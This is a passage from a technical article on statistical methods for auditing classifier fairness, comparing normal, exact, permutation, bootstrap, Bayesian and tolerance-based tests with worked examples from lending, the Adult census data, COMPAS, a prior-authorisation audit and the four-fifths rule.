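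A large-sample formula can make results for such a small group look more certain than they are. Ferrara and colleagues trained a classifier on Adult, a census dataset, to predict who earns more than $50,000. One set of test records contained two girls under 18 from the race category "Other". The classifier gave neither of them a positive prediction, compared with about 20% of everyone else. The normal 95% interval for this gap in selection rates runs from −0.204 to −0.192, so a test based on it would indicate a violation with high confidence, even though the group has only two people.

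This happens because the formula estimates the group's variance as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, which is zero whenever $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, however small $n$ is, so the interval's width comes entirely from the roughly 16,000 other people. A TPR has the same problem if a group has two actual positives and the classifier classifies both correctly. The pooled standard error would be about 0.28 here, giving a $Z$ of only −0.70, so the example is stronger evidence against the separate formula than against z-tests in general. The normal approximation is still unreliable for a group of two, even with the pooled formula.

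### Fisher's exact test

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, call a test exact if its false-alarm rate never exceeds α, at any sample size and for any TPR the two groups share. Covering every shared TPR is the hard part, because the null hypothesis doesn't specify its value, and the spread of the observed gap depends on it.

Fisher's exact test removes the unknown TPR by holding the total number of true positives fixed. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, use a small table that shows how. Read as an audit, it has ten actual positives in each group, of whom the classifier recognises one in group 1 and five in group 2. Take the total of six as given. If equal opportunity holds, any six of the twenty people were equally likely to be the ones recognised. With $t$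 true positives in total, the probability that $x$ of them fall in group 1 is

$$\Pr(x \mid t) = \binom{n_1^+}{x}\binom{n_2^+}{t-x}\Big/\binom{n_1^++n_2^+}{t}.$$

There are 38,760 ways to choose six people from twenty. Of these, 2,520 give the observed split of one and five, and 210 give a split of none and six. The usual two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one, which here are these two and the same splits with the groups swapped. Together they account for 5,460 of the 38,760 ways, so the p-value is 0.141. The z-test gives 0.051 for the same table.

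The large difference comes from how few outcomes remain. The table has 121 possible outcomes when the total number of true positives can vary, but only seven when it is fixed at six. The next p-value below 0.141 is 0.011, for a split of none and six. An auditor using the 0.05 level can therefore reject only at the most lopsided split, and her false-alarm rate, given six true positives, is 1.1% instead of 5%. Statisticians call such a test conservative because its false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level, but it misses more real gaps than necessary.

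For the bank's larger table, Fisher's p-value is 0.110, close to the z-test's 0.105. Another common version of Fisher's test doubles the one-sided p-value and gives 0.158. Most of the difference between the two versions comes from the possible outcome of 8 false negatives in group 2, which is as far below the expected 12 as the observed 16 is above it. The usual version leaves this outcome out because it is very slightly more likely than 16. Fay and Hunsberger generally prefer the doubled version because it more strictly limits how often an auditor wrongly concludes that a particular group fares worse. The auditor should pick the version before she sees the counts.

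### Exact tests without a fixed total

An unconditional exact test lets the total number of true positives vary, as it does in a real audit. The auditor first ranks all possible tables by how strongly they suggest a gap, for instance by the size of $Z$. She then picks a common TPR and adds up the probabilities of all tables that rank at least as high as hers. Finally she repeats the sum for every common TPR from 0 to 1 and takes the largest result as her p-value:

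$$p\text{-value} = \sup_{0\le p\le 1}\ \sum_{(x_1,x_2)\,:\,|Z(x_1,x_2)|\ge|Z_{\text{obs}}|} \binom{n_1^+}{x_1}\binom{n_2^+}{x_2}\,p^{x_1+x_2}(1-p)^{n_1^++n_2^+-x_1-x_2}.$$

In the example with ten actual positives per group, 50 of the 121 possible tables rank at least as high as the observed one. Their combined probability is 0.052 if the common TPR is 0.5 and 0.057 if it is 0.4. The p-value is the maximum of this probability over all common TPRs, which is 0.062, at a TPR of about 0.32. This test has the same guarantee as Fisher's test, and its p-value is much closer than Fisher's to the z-test's 0.051.

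Frank Yates argued that a test should treat the total number of successes as fixed because the total contains almost no information about the difference between the groups. He also thought that the case for unconditional tests relied too much on fixed significance levels. Choi and colleagues agree that conditioning loses very little information, and they attribute the disagreement to p-values, which depend on tables that did not occur. They would instead report a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed data. That is reasonable for someone weighing evidence, but an auditor who has committed to a 5% false-alarm rate gains nothing from a test whose actual rate is 1%.

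The unconditional test looks like the better choice for her. One version, Boschloo's test, ranks the tables by Fisher's p-value and is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's test. When power matters, Fay and Hunsberger recommend a similar test that ranks tables by the one-sided mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed table. They suggest using the mid-p-value on its own only when a strict guarantee is not essential.

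Unconditional tests have oddities too. An auditor could lose a significant result by collecting one more record, whatever its outcome. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, comparing five successes out of nine with seven out of seven gives a p-value of 0.0496. Adding an eighth person to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05, to 0.051 if that person is a success and 0.172 if that person is a failure.

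### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test finds out how large a gap chance can produce by shuffling the data. In the basic version that DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, start from, the auditor pools the records of both groups and reassigns the group labels at random. Each person's features, true label and prediction stay together. She recomputes the gap, repeats this thousands of times, and takes as her p-value the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. (The paper's printed algorithm counts the shuffles with a smaller statistic and does not divide by the number of shuffles, so it needs correcting before use.)

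Shuffling treats the two groups as interchangeable, so the test is exact for the strong null hypothesis that features and labels have the same joint distribution in both groups. Equal opportunity is a much weaker condition that requires only equal TPRs. Two groups can meet it and still have very different shares of actual positives, in which case the basic permutation test can be invalid.

DiCiccio and colleagues simulated this case with 200 people per group, of whom about 80% were actual positives in one group and 20% in the other. The TPR was 0.9 in both, so equal opportunity held. With about 160 and 40 actual positives, the standard error of the TPR gap is 0.053. Shuffling gives each group about 100 actual positives, which reduces the standard error to 0.042. The test therefore rejects when the observed gap exceeds about 1.57 of its actual standard errors instead of 1.96, which should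 produce false alarms about 11.7% of the time. In 10,000 simulations at the 0.05 level, the false-alarm rate was 12.2%.

Their remedy, called studentising, is to divide each gap by its separate standard error, recalculated after every shuffle. In large samples, the result is approximately standard normal in both the real and the shuffled data, so the mismatch disappears. In the same simulation, the false-alarm rate fell to 4.9%. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) gives the general theory. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the studentised test is exact if the two distributions are identical, but only asymptotically valid if just the quantity under test is equal. So for small groups that differ in composition, the auditor still relies on a large-sample result.

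A simpler fix for a gap in TPRs is to shuffle group labels only among the actual positives. DiCiccio and colleagues describe shuffling within each outcome and call it valid when the features of the actual positives have the same distribution in both groups, and likewise for the actual negatives. A test of TPRs requires a weaker condition because it uses only a yes-or-no prediction for each actual positive, and under equal opportunity those predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The shuffle therefore gives an exact test of equal opportunity when records are independent.

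This restricted shuffle is Fisher's exact test done by simulation, since it fixes the total number of true positives and makes every assignment equally likely. For the bank, ranking shuffles by the absolute gap gives a p-value of 0.155, because the mirror outcome of 8 false negatives now counts. Permutation tests are more useful for measures with no simple formula.

Permutation tests can also lack power. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a method that searches for subgroups on which a model performs differently, a permutation test had almost no power at moderate effect sizes, while the fluctuation test detected some of the differences. Searching for subgroups is a different task from testing one gap between two known groups, so this result is only weak evidence about the studentised test here.

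### Resampling with the bootstrap

The bootstrap resamples people with replacement within each group. For the bank, the auditor would draw 100 of group 1's actual positives and 50 of group 2's, some of them more than once, and compute the gap in true-positive rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an interval.

For a single TPR, the bootstrap adds almost nothing to the formula. The number of true positives in a resample is binomial with success probability $\hat p_g$, so the variance of the resampled gaps is exactly the square of the separate standard error. The bank's interval again runs from about −0.03 to 0.27. If the classifier recognised every actual positive in a group, the group's TPR is 1 in every resample, so it again seems to have no sampling error. In the Adult example with two girls, the bootstrap interval matches the normal one to three decimal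 places.

The bootstrap also did badly in DiCiccio and colleagues' larger simulation, giving false alarms in 10.8% of cases at the 0.05 level. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) studied language models' accuracy scores, which are also proportions. When there were few questions, both bootstrap and normal intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. The bootstrap is therefore probably not a solution when a group is too small for the z-test.

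### The Bayesian test

A Bayesian test starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of the TPRs are plausible before the data arrive. The data turn it into a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. Ferrara and colleagues use the same four cells as in their theorem, the false negatives and true positives of each group. Their default prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one, with all four parameters equal to 1. This flat prior treats every combination of cell probabilities as equally plausible. To get the posterior, the auditor adds the observed counts:

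$$(q_1,q_2,q_3,q_4)\mid\text{data} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1+FN_1,\ 1+TP_1,\ 1+FN_2,\ 1+TP_2).$$

She then draws many sets of cell probabilities from the posterior and computes the gap in TPRs for each. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of these gaps gives the 95% credible interval. If the interval excludes zero, she rejects equal opportunity.

The two TPRs are independent under this posterior, and each follows a beta distribution, $p_g \sim \text{Beta}(1+TP_g,\ 1+FN_g)$. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same calculation for comparing two models on separate sets of questions. For the bank, the posteriors are Beta(81, 21) and Beta(35, 17), and the credible interval for the gap runs from about −0.025 to 0.27. This is close to the normal interval, even though two of the bank's counts are below 30. The posterior also gives the probability that group 1 has the higher TPR, about 95%, which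 a p-value cannot provide.

The Bayesian method differs much more from the z-test when groups are tiny. If a group has two actual positives and the classifier recognises both, the posterior is Beta(3, 1), and its 95% interval for the TPR runs from 0.29 to 0.99. This seems a far more sensible summary of data from two people than an estimate of 1 with a standard error of zero.

Bowyer and colleagues found that these Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at every sample size they tried, from 3 to 100. But their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat prior that the method assumes, which guarantees good coverage on average. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the normal-approximation intervals. This result is more informative, but it is weaker than an exact test's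 guarantee, which holds at every TPR.

They also cite a result by the statistician Patricia Altham that links the two approaches. Fisher's one-sided p-value equals a posterior probability under a prior weighted strongly against the observed gap. For the bank, this prior amounts to adding one imaginary recognised borrower to group 2 and one imaginary missed borrower to group 1. Fisher's test is conservative partly because of this implicit prior.

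### How much the prior matters

The table shows how the prior affected 95% intervals for the selection-rate gap in four groups from Adult. The data-based priors use the frequencies of true labels in the training data, and a larger weight gives them more influence.

| Method | Other race, under 18, female (2 people) | Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male (12) | White, over 65, female (210) | Black (1,522) |
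|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.130 to −0.097 |
| Bootstrap | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.130 to −0.098 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.127 to −0.097 |
| Bayesian, data-based prior, weight 1 | −0.236 to 0.037 | −0.196 to 0.052 | −0.179 to −0.123 | −0.138 to −0.113 |
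| Bayesian, data-based prior, weight 5 | −0.195 to 0.000 | −0.156 to 0.011 | −0.176 to −0.128 | −0.139 to −0.113 |

The methods nearly agree with 210 people or more, but with two people, the choice of prior moves the upper limit from 0.488 to 0.000. A slightly stronger prior might have changed the conclusion.

The flat prior also gives a strange result for the group of two. The classifier turned down both girls, yet the group's expected selection rate under the posterior is 0.25, above the 0.198 for everyone else. The posterior estimate is therefore that the classifier slightly favours girls like them. This happens because a flat prior on a rate is centred on one half, and two observations cannot move the estimate far from there. The interval for the gap does not contain the observed value of −0.198.

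Ferrara and colleagues use credible intervals as a test at level α, but the test's false-alarm rate can exceed α in small groups, even though they describe the intervals as calibrated for any sample size. Suppose everyone else's TPR is known to be 0.85 and a group has one actual positive, whom the classifier misses. Under the flat prior, the probability that the group's TPR exceeds 0.85 is $0.15^2$, or 2.25%. This is below the 2.5% cutoff, so the test rejects equal opportunity based on one person. A classifier with a TPR of 0.85 in both groups would miss that person 15% of the time, three times the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. An exact test would never reject in this case.

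A credible interval is not designed to control errors at each fixed TPR, so an auditor should not present the result as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

### The experiments behind the threshold of 30

Ferrara and colleagues' rule switches from the Bayesian test to the normal one once all four counts reach 30. They tested it on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, 1,000 German loan applicants and 649 Portuguese secondary-school students. They split each dataset at random 20 times, using two thirds of the records to train XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with its default settings. Some protected groups were defined by a combination of attributes.

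On COMPAS, a fixed cut-off of 0.1 flagged one small group in every split, while the credible intervals were too wide to reject equality. The researchers also tried a score that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, but no single cut-off on that score could reproduce their own conclusions. The criteria disagree, and we can't tell which is right without knowing which groups the classifiers really treated differently.

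To justify the number 30, they point to a common rule of thumb and to an experiment on Adult. They varied the threshold and counted the violations their rule detected over all groups and splits:

| Smallest count required for the normal test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 1,159 | 1,144 | 1,118 | 1,098 | 1,097 | 1,097 | 1,096 | 1,098 | 1,097 |

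The count falls by 61 between thresholds of 1 and 10 and then barely moves. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that 30 is a safe choice, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the normal and Bayesian tests detect nearly the same number of violations in these data once every count reaches about 10. Both tests could still have the wrong error rate, and a stable total can hide changes that cancel out. The 20 splits also reuse the same records, and many of the groups overlap, so the experiment provides far fewer than a thousand independent checks.

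The experiment may also understate how badly the normal test performs. Even a threshold of 1 sends every comparison with an empty cell to the Bayesian test, so the count leaves out the normal test's most extreme failures. The group of two girls is excluded this way because neither received a positive prediction. A proper validation of the threshold would simulate classifiers with known TPRs and measure how often each test rejects.

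Nearly all of these numbers concern selection rates. For equal opportunity, the paper only plots the wider intervals for Adult and COMPAS and does not repeat the threshold experiment, so the rule of 30 has little direct support for TPRs. The rule may be stricter than necessary, since the bank's intervals are nearly identical. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the case.

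### When no test can decide

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of unfairness. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone and map it for selection rates. If the classifier predicts negative for 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six negative predictions to count as disadvantaged under their test. If the classifier predicts negative for 90%, even a group with only negative predictions needs at least 35 people.

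The same calculation works for TPRs. Suppose the TPR for everyone else is 0.76, and the classifier recognises every actual positive in a small group. With a flat prior, the group needs at least 13 actual positives before the Bayesian test provides enough evidence that the classifier favours it.

Exact tests have the same limit. With four actual positives in each group, Fisher's two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects only if the classifier recognises all four in one group and none in the other. If the true TPRs were 0.9 and 0.4, the test would reject about 8.5% of the time.

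A prior can narrow the interval only by adding outside information. The data-based priors in the Adult example pull the predicted selection rates towards the frequencies of the true labels in the training data. If those labels reflect past discrimination, the prior makes a discriminatory classifier look more normal. If an auditor has good outside evidence, such as an earlier audit of the same classifier, a prior is a sensible way to use it. Without such evidence, she needs more actual positives from the small group.

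## The tolerance view: testing for a gap that matters

Collecting more actual positives solves the small-group problem, but with enough of them, the z-test can reject equal opportunity over a gap too small to matter.

### Statistical and practical significance

Suppose a large lender has 100,000 actual positives in each group, and its classifier correctly identifies 80.0% of them in group 1 and 79.5% in group 2. The standard error is 0.0018, so the gap of half a percentage point gives a $Z$ of 2.78 and a two-sided p-value of 0.005, and the auditor rejects the hypothesis of equal opportunity.

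A small lender has 50 actual positives in each group, with TPRs of 0.80 and 0.65. Here the standard error is 0.089 and $Z$ is 1.68, so the auditor does not reject, although the gap is thirty times as large. (Fifty people cannot produce a rate of exactly 0.65, but with 32 or 33 of them recognised, $Z$ is 1.78 or 1.58 and the verdict is the same.)

For the large lender, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.0015 to 0.0085, which excludes a gap of one percentage point or more. For the small lender, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, so the classifier could be fair or much worse for group 2.

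An observed gap is statistically significant if it would be surprising if the true gap were zero, and practically significant if it is large enough to matter. The z-test tests only for statistical significance. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim likewise point out that a significant result in a test of selection rates can reflect a large sample as much as discriminatory behaviour.

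In practice, the test of exact equality also has a tolerance, but the sample size determines it. The auditor rejects equality at the large lender if the observed gap exceeds about 0.0035, and at the small lender only if it exceeds 0.175. On the tolerance view, she should set the tolerance herself.

### Two tests with opposite burdens of proof

Let $\delta$ be the tolerance, and suppose the auditor is worried about group 2. She can use $\delta$ in two ways, depending on who has the burden of proof.

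If the burden is on whoever alleges unfairness, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at most the tolerance, $p_1 - p_2 \le \delta$. The statistic is

$$Z_V = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \delta}{SE_{\text{sep}}},$$

and the auditor declares a violation when it exceeds $z_{1-\alpha}$, or 1.645 for α = 0.05. The null hypothesis covers a whole range of gaps, but she only needs to set the critical value for a true gap of exactly $\delta$, because any smaller gap produces fewer false alarms. If a gap in either direction would count as a violation, she can run the test both ways with a critical value of 1.96.

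If the burden is on whoever claims fairness, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, $|p_1 - p_2| \ge \delta$. The auditor now needs two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

$$\frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 - \delta}{SE_{\text{sep}}} < -z_{1-\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 + \delta}{SE_{\text{sep}}} > z_{1-\alpha}.$$

She concludes that the classifier is within tolerance only if both inequalities hold. This is called an equivalence test. Each of its two tests can use the full α because the true gap cannot be both above $\delta$ and below $-\delta$. To claim fairness falsely, she would have to reject whichever null hypothesis is true, which happens with probability at most about α. She can run the same procedure by checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

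An auditor who only wants to rule out a disadvantage to group 2 can drop the second inequality, which leaves a non-inferiority test. Besse and colleagues propose such a test for the ratio of selection rates, with the null hypothesis that the ratio is at or below a threshold such as 0.8. In their German credit example, the interval contains 0.8, so the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. It makes no difference on the Adult census data, where their logistic classifier selects women at 0.25 times the rate of men, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.30, all below 0.8.

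The table shows the results of both tests on TPRs, with a tolerance of 0.05. The last row has the same rates as the bank but ten times as many people.

| Actual positives | TPRs | $Z$ for exact equality | (Gap − 0.05) / SE | (Gap + 0.05) / SE | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 0.800, 0.795 | 2.78 | −25.0 | 30.6 | Within tolerance |
| 50 and 50 | 0.80, 0.65 | 1.68 | 1.14 | 2.27 | Inconclusive |
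| 100 and 50 (the bank) | 0.80, 0.68 | 1.62 | 0.91 | 2.20 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.80, 0.68 | 5.13 | 2.87 | 6.97 | Violation |

The test of exact equality rejects in both the first and last rows, although one classifier is well within tolerance and the other is well outside it.

The equivalence test also removes the incentive to collect little data. With the bank's standard error of 0.077, the 90% interval extends 0.127 on either side of the estimate. Even if the two observed TPRs were identical, the bank could not show that the gap is within a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.1. It would need data on more actual positives to claim fairness.

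### Why the pooled standard error no longer fits

Both tests use the separate standard error. The TPRs differ by $\delta$ at the edge of the tolerance, so the pooled formula has no common rate to estimate.

The mistake can be serious when the groups differ in size. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 actual positives and a true TPR of 0.95, group 2 has 50 and a true TPR of 0.85, and the tolerance is 0.10. The gap is exactly at the tolerance, so the violation test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The true standard error is 0.051, and most of it comes from group 2. But the pooled TPR is about 0.945 because most of the positives are in group 1, and this makes the pooled standard error only 0.033. With that standard error, the test would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. More data would not help, because both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

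If the larger group had the lower TPR, the pooled standard error would be too large and she would miss violations. The proper equivalent of pooling is to estimate the two TPRs constrained to differ by exactly $\delta$. That takes more work than the separate formula and gives nearly the same answer in large samples.

### Empirical likelihood

Two recent papers build tolerance tests from empirical likelihood, a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data. It gives every record a weight, with the weights summing to one. Without further constraints, the product of the weights is largest when they are all equal. The auditor then requires the weighted data to show a candidate gap, finds the weights with the largest product under that constraint, and compares this product with the unconstrained maximum. If it is much smaller, the candidate fits the data poorly. When the candidate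 is the true gap, minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the constrained product to the unconstrained one approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several groups at once. In its simulations, the intervals came closer to the intended coverage than bootstrap intervals and took far less time to compute. The method was also more robust than a t-test to skewed data. These advantages matter less for TPRs, because each actual positive contributes only a zero or a one. If the auditor compares one group's TPR with a known target, the weights simplify and the statistic becomes the ordinary likelihood ratio for a binomial count.

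The framework uses different null hypotheses for two tasks. To flag groups as unfair, it tests whether each group's gap exceeds a tolerance. To certify a model as fair, it tests whether every gap is exactly zero and certifies the model if the test does not reject. This certification rule is a mistake because it would certify the small lender's model despite its 15-point gap, and certifying fairness requires an equivalence test instead.

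*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, October 2026) replaces those two tasks with violation certification and sensitivity screening. Certification is for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful. Screening is for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than raising an extra alert. In both, the auditor chooses the direction of the gap in advance and tests whether the gap in that direction exceeds the tolerance.

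The certification test compares the best fit among acceptable gaps with the best fit among all gaps in the chosen direction. If the true gap equals the tolerance, the estimate falls below the tolerance in about half of samples, which makes the statistic zero. In the other half, the statistic behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. The critical value for α = 0.05 is therefore 2.71, the square of 1.645. In large samples, the test agrees with $Z_V$. The false-alarm rate is 5% when the true gap equals the tolerance and approaches zero for any smaller gap as the sample size grows.

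In screening, the auditor splits a group into two halves and pairs their members. The first part of the statistic uses the differences within pairs. The second part uses the sums of the pairs and counts only if the estimated gap exceeds the tolerance by a set margin. The two halves come from the same group and have the same expected value, so the first part carries no information about the gap. It only adds false alarms, at a rate of about 5%, however fair the classifier is.

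The paper tests these methods on 26 groups that share 1,000 simulated records, with a tolerance of 0.25 for a measure whose standard deviation is 1. With normal data, when every group was exactly at the tolerance, certification wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the two screening tests did so in 27% and 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by 0.25, certification found 29% of the violations and the more sensitive screening test found 59%.

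For an early-warning system, an auditor can get a better trade-off between false alarms and power by raising α in the ordinary violation test. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive screening test has a large-sample false-alarm rate of 12.6% for a single group whose true gap equals the tolerance. If the true gap exceeds the tolerance by two standard errors, the paper's formula gives a power of 74%. The violation test with α set to 12.6% has a power of 80%, and its false alarms disappear for gaps well inside the tolerance. The distinction between certification and screening is useful, and changing α is enough to implement it.

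### A certificate that depends on the comparison group

Tang and colleagues apply the October method to COMPAS, comparing the precision of high-risk predictions for African-American and Caucasian defendants. Precision is higher for African-American defendants, and the lower bound for the gap at 90% confidence is 2.51 percentage points. The method certifies a violation at both 90% and 95% confidence with a tolerance of one point, but not with a tolerance of three points.

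These bounds treat the precision for Caucasian defendants as known. The theory requires any error in this target to be negligible, but the target comes from the same dataset and a smaller group. In the records that the news organisation ProPublica published, 1,369 of the 2,174 African-American defendants with scores of 5 or more reoffended, as did 505 of the 854 Caucasian defendants with such scores. Precision is therefore 63.0% and 59.1%, a gap of 3.8 points.

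Allowing for sampling error only in the first rate reproduces the bound of 2.51 points. Allowing for it in both rates lowers the bound to about 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 95%. At 95%, the auditor can no longer certify a violation even with the one-point tolerance.

The same shortcut would change the bank's result. If its auditor treated group 1's TPR of 0.80 as a known target, the likelihood ratio test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.046 for group 2, whereas comparing two estimated rates gives 0.105.

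### Anterior's audit

In March 2026, Anterior, a company that automates prior authorisation, published *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, an audit of its own system. In prior authorisation, an insurer checks that a treatment meets its medical criteria before agreeing to pay. Anterior's system uses language models to read a patient's records and recommends either approval or further review by a person. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error.

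They used a two-proportion z-test only as a first screen. Their main criterion was whether the 95% interval for the difference in error rates lay within ±5 percentage points, which they considered the smallest difference that mattered in this work. They then repeated the comparison with a regression that adjusted for the medical guideline in each case and one other characteristic at a time, because some guidelines produce more errors than others.

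| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval, unadjusted (points) | Lowest and highest limits after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | −1.11 to 1.69 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | −1.24 to 1.57 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | −5.79 to 5.69 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | −3.02 to 2.69 |

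The z-test did not reject equality in any of the four comparisons, but the intervals justify more confidence in some of these results than in others. The intervals for sex and age would fit even within ±2 points. For race, the unadjusted interval just fits within ±5 points, but all three adjusted intervals extend beyond that range.

Selvaraj and colleagues therefore call the result for race inconclusive. They also cite a power of 0.51 for detecting a five-point difference, but this is a weaker reason. Low power is a problem when an auditor draws conclusions from a failure to reject equality. An interval that lies within the tolerance already reflects the small sample, so low power would be no reason to discount it if the unadjusted comparison were the right one.

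The five-point tolerance is generous for errors this rare. One group's error rate could rise from 5.8% to 10.7%, nearly double, and still be within it. The audit also does not measure equal opportunity, because it combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary reviews. A group could have more unnecessary reviews but fewer wrongful approvals, and its overall error rate would look normal. An equal-opportunity audit would take only the cases that the nurses approved and compare how often the system approved them in each group.

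### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance in fairness auditing comes from American employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Many developers now treat this ratio as a legal standard for algorithms.

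Raghavan and Kim explain that federal agencies used the four-fifths rule only as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a disparity smaller than the rule's threshold could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the sample was small.

In court, a plaintiff must first produce evidence, usually statistical, of a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. At the first stage, courts commonly apply Fisher's exact test or a chi-squared test, and some also consider whether the disparity is large enough to matter. A ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for the plaintiff to pass this stage.

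Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have shown adverse impact against men under the rule. The evidence against the larger firm is stronger, though still modest. A z-test on its hiring rates gives a p-value of 0.102, which is not quite significant even at the 10% level that courts sometimes use.

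A ratio threshold also allows larger gaps when rates are high. Hiring 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants gives a ratio of 0.75 and fails the rule. Hiring 90% and 73% gives 0.81 and passes, despite a gap of 17 points. TPRs are often high, so an auditor who applied the rule to them would accept large gaps. With TPRs of 0.90 and 0.73, the classifier would miss 10% of actual positives in one group and 27% in the other.

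The four-fifths rule was written for selection rates. Courts look back at whom an employer selected, and often nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A developer with labelled data can measure TPRs before deployment, but the rule does not define how large a gap between them is tolerable.

The Guidelines may also lose much of their official standing. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department said their framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations the next month, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dispute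 the opinion. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that a rescission by the EEOC would not bind the other agencies that use the Guidelines.

### The case for testing exact equality

Someone who tests exact equality can object that a tolerance is a value judgement presented as a statistical setting. Zero is the only gap that follows from the definition of equal opportunity. At the large lender, the half-point gap means the classifier misses 500 more creditworthy people in group 2 than it would at group 1's rate. A five-point tolerance would allow 5,000. Statistics cannot determine whether that is acceptable, and the people missed may have had no say in choosing the tolerance.

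The auditee may also choose a tolerance that suits it. In the COMPAS example, a tolerance of one point gives a different verdict from a tolerance of three. Anterior chose its own band, although Selvaraj and colleagues say they fixed it in advance and used it for every comparison. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model for disparities in selection rates, remove the features that contribute to them, and rebuild the model until it passes. With a published tolerance of five points, a developer could stop once the gap fell to 4.9 points, without asking why it exists.

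But developers can also make a test of exact equality stop rejecting, either by tuning the model or by evaluating it on fewer people. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends requiring the auditor to justify the tolerance before she sees the results, which at least makes the choice visible. She can then use the same tolerance to plan the sample, as Singh and colleagues do, and in sequential tests that check the gap as data arrive.

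The objection that there is no agreed tolerance for a TPR gap is harder to answer. Auditors use cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1 for the difference mainly by convention, and they could equally limit the ratio of TPRs or of miss rates. A tolerance that is reasonable for loan decisions may be far too large for a cancer test.

An auditor can partly avoid the choice by reporting which tolerances the data would support. She could declare a violation against group 2 at any tolerance below the lower end of the 90% interval, and an equivalence test would support a claim of fairness at any tolerance larger than both ends in absolute value. For the large lender, she could declare a violation at any tolerance below 0.002 and accept a claim of fairness at any above 0.008. For the bank, the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.247, so she could not declare a violation at any tolerance, and could accept a claim of fairness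 only at tolerances above about 25 percentage points.

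## Pooled or separate standard errors: a worked test on census data

The bank's two standard errors, 0.074 and 0.077, are so close that it hardly matters which one the auditor uses. The choice matters more when one group is much larger than the other and the two TPRs are far apart. Both conditions hold in the census example that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use to illustrate their method, where they test whether an income classifier recognises high-earning women as often as high-earning men.

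### The data and the classifier

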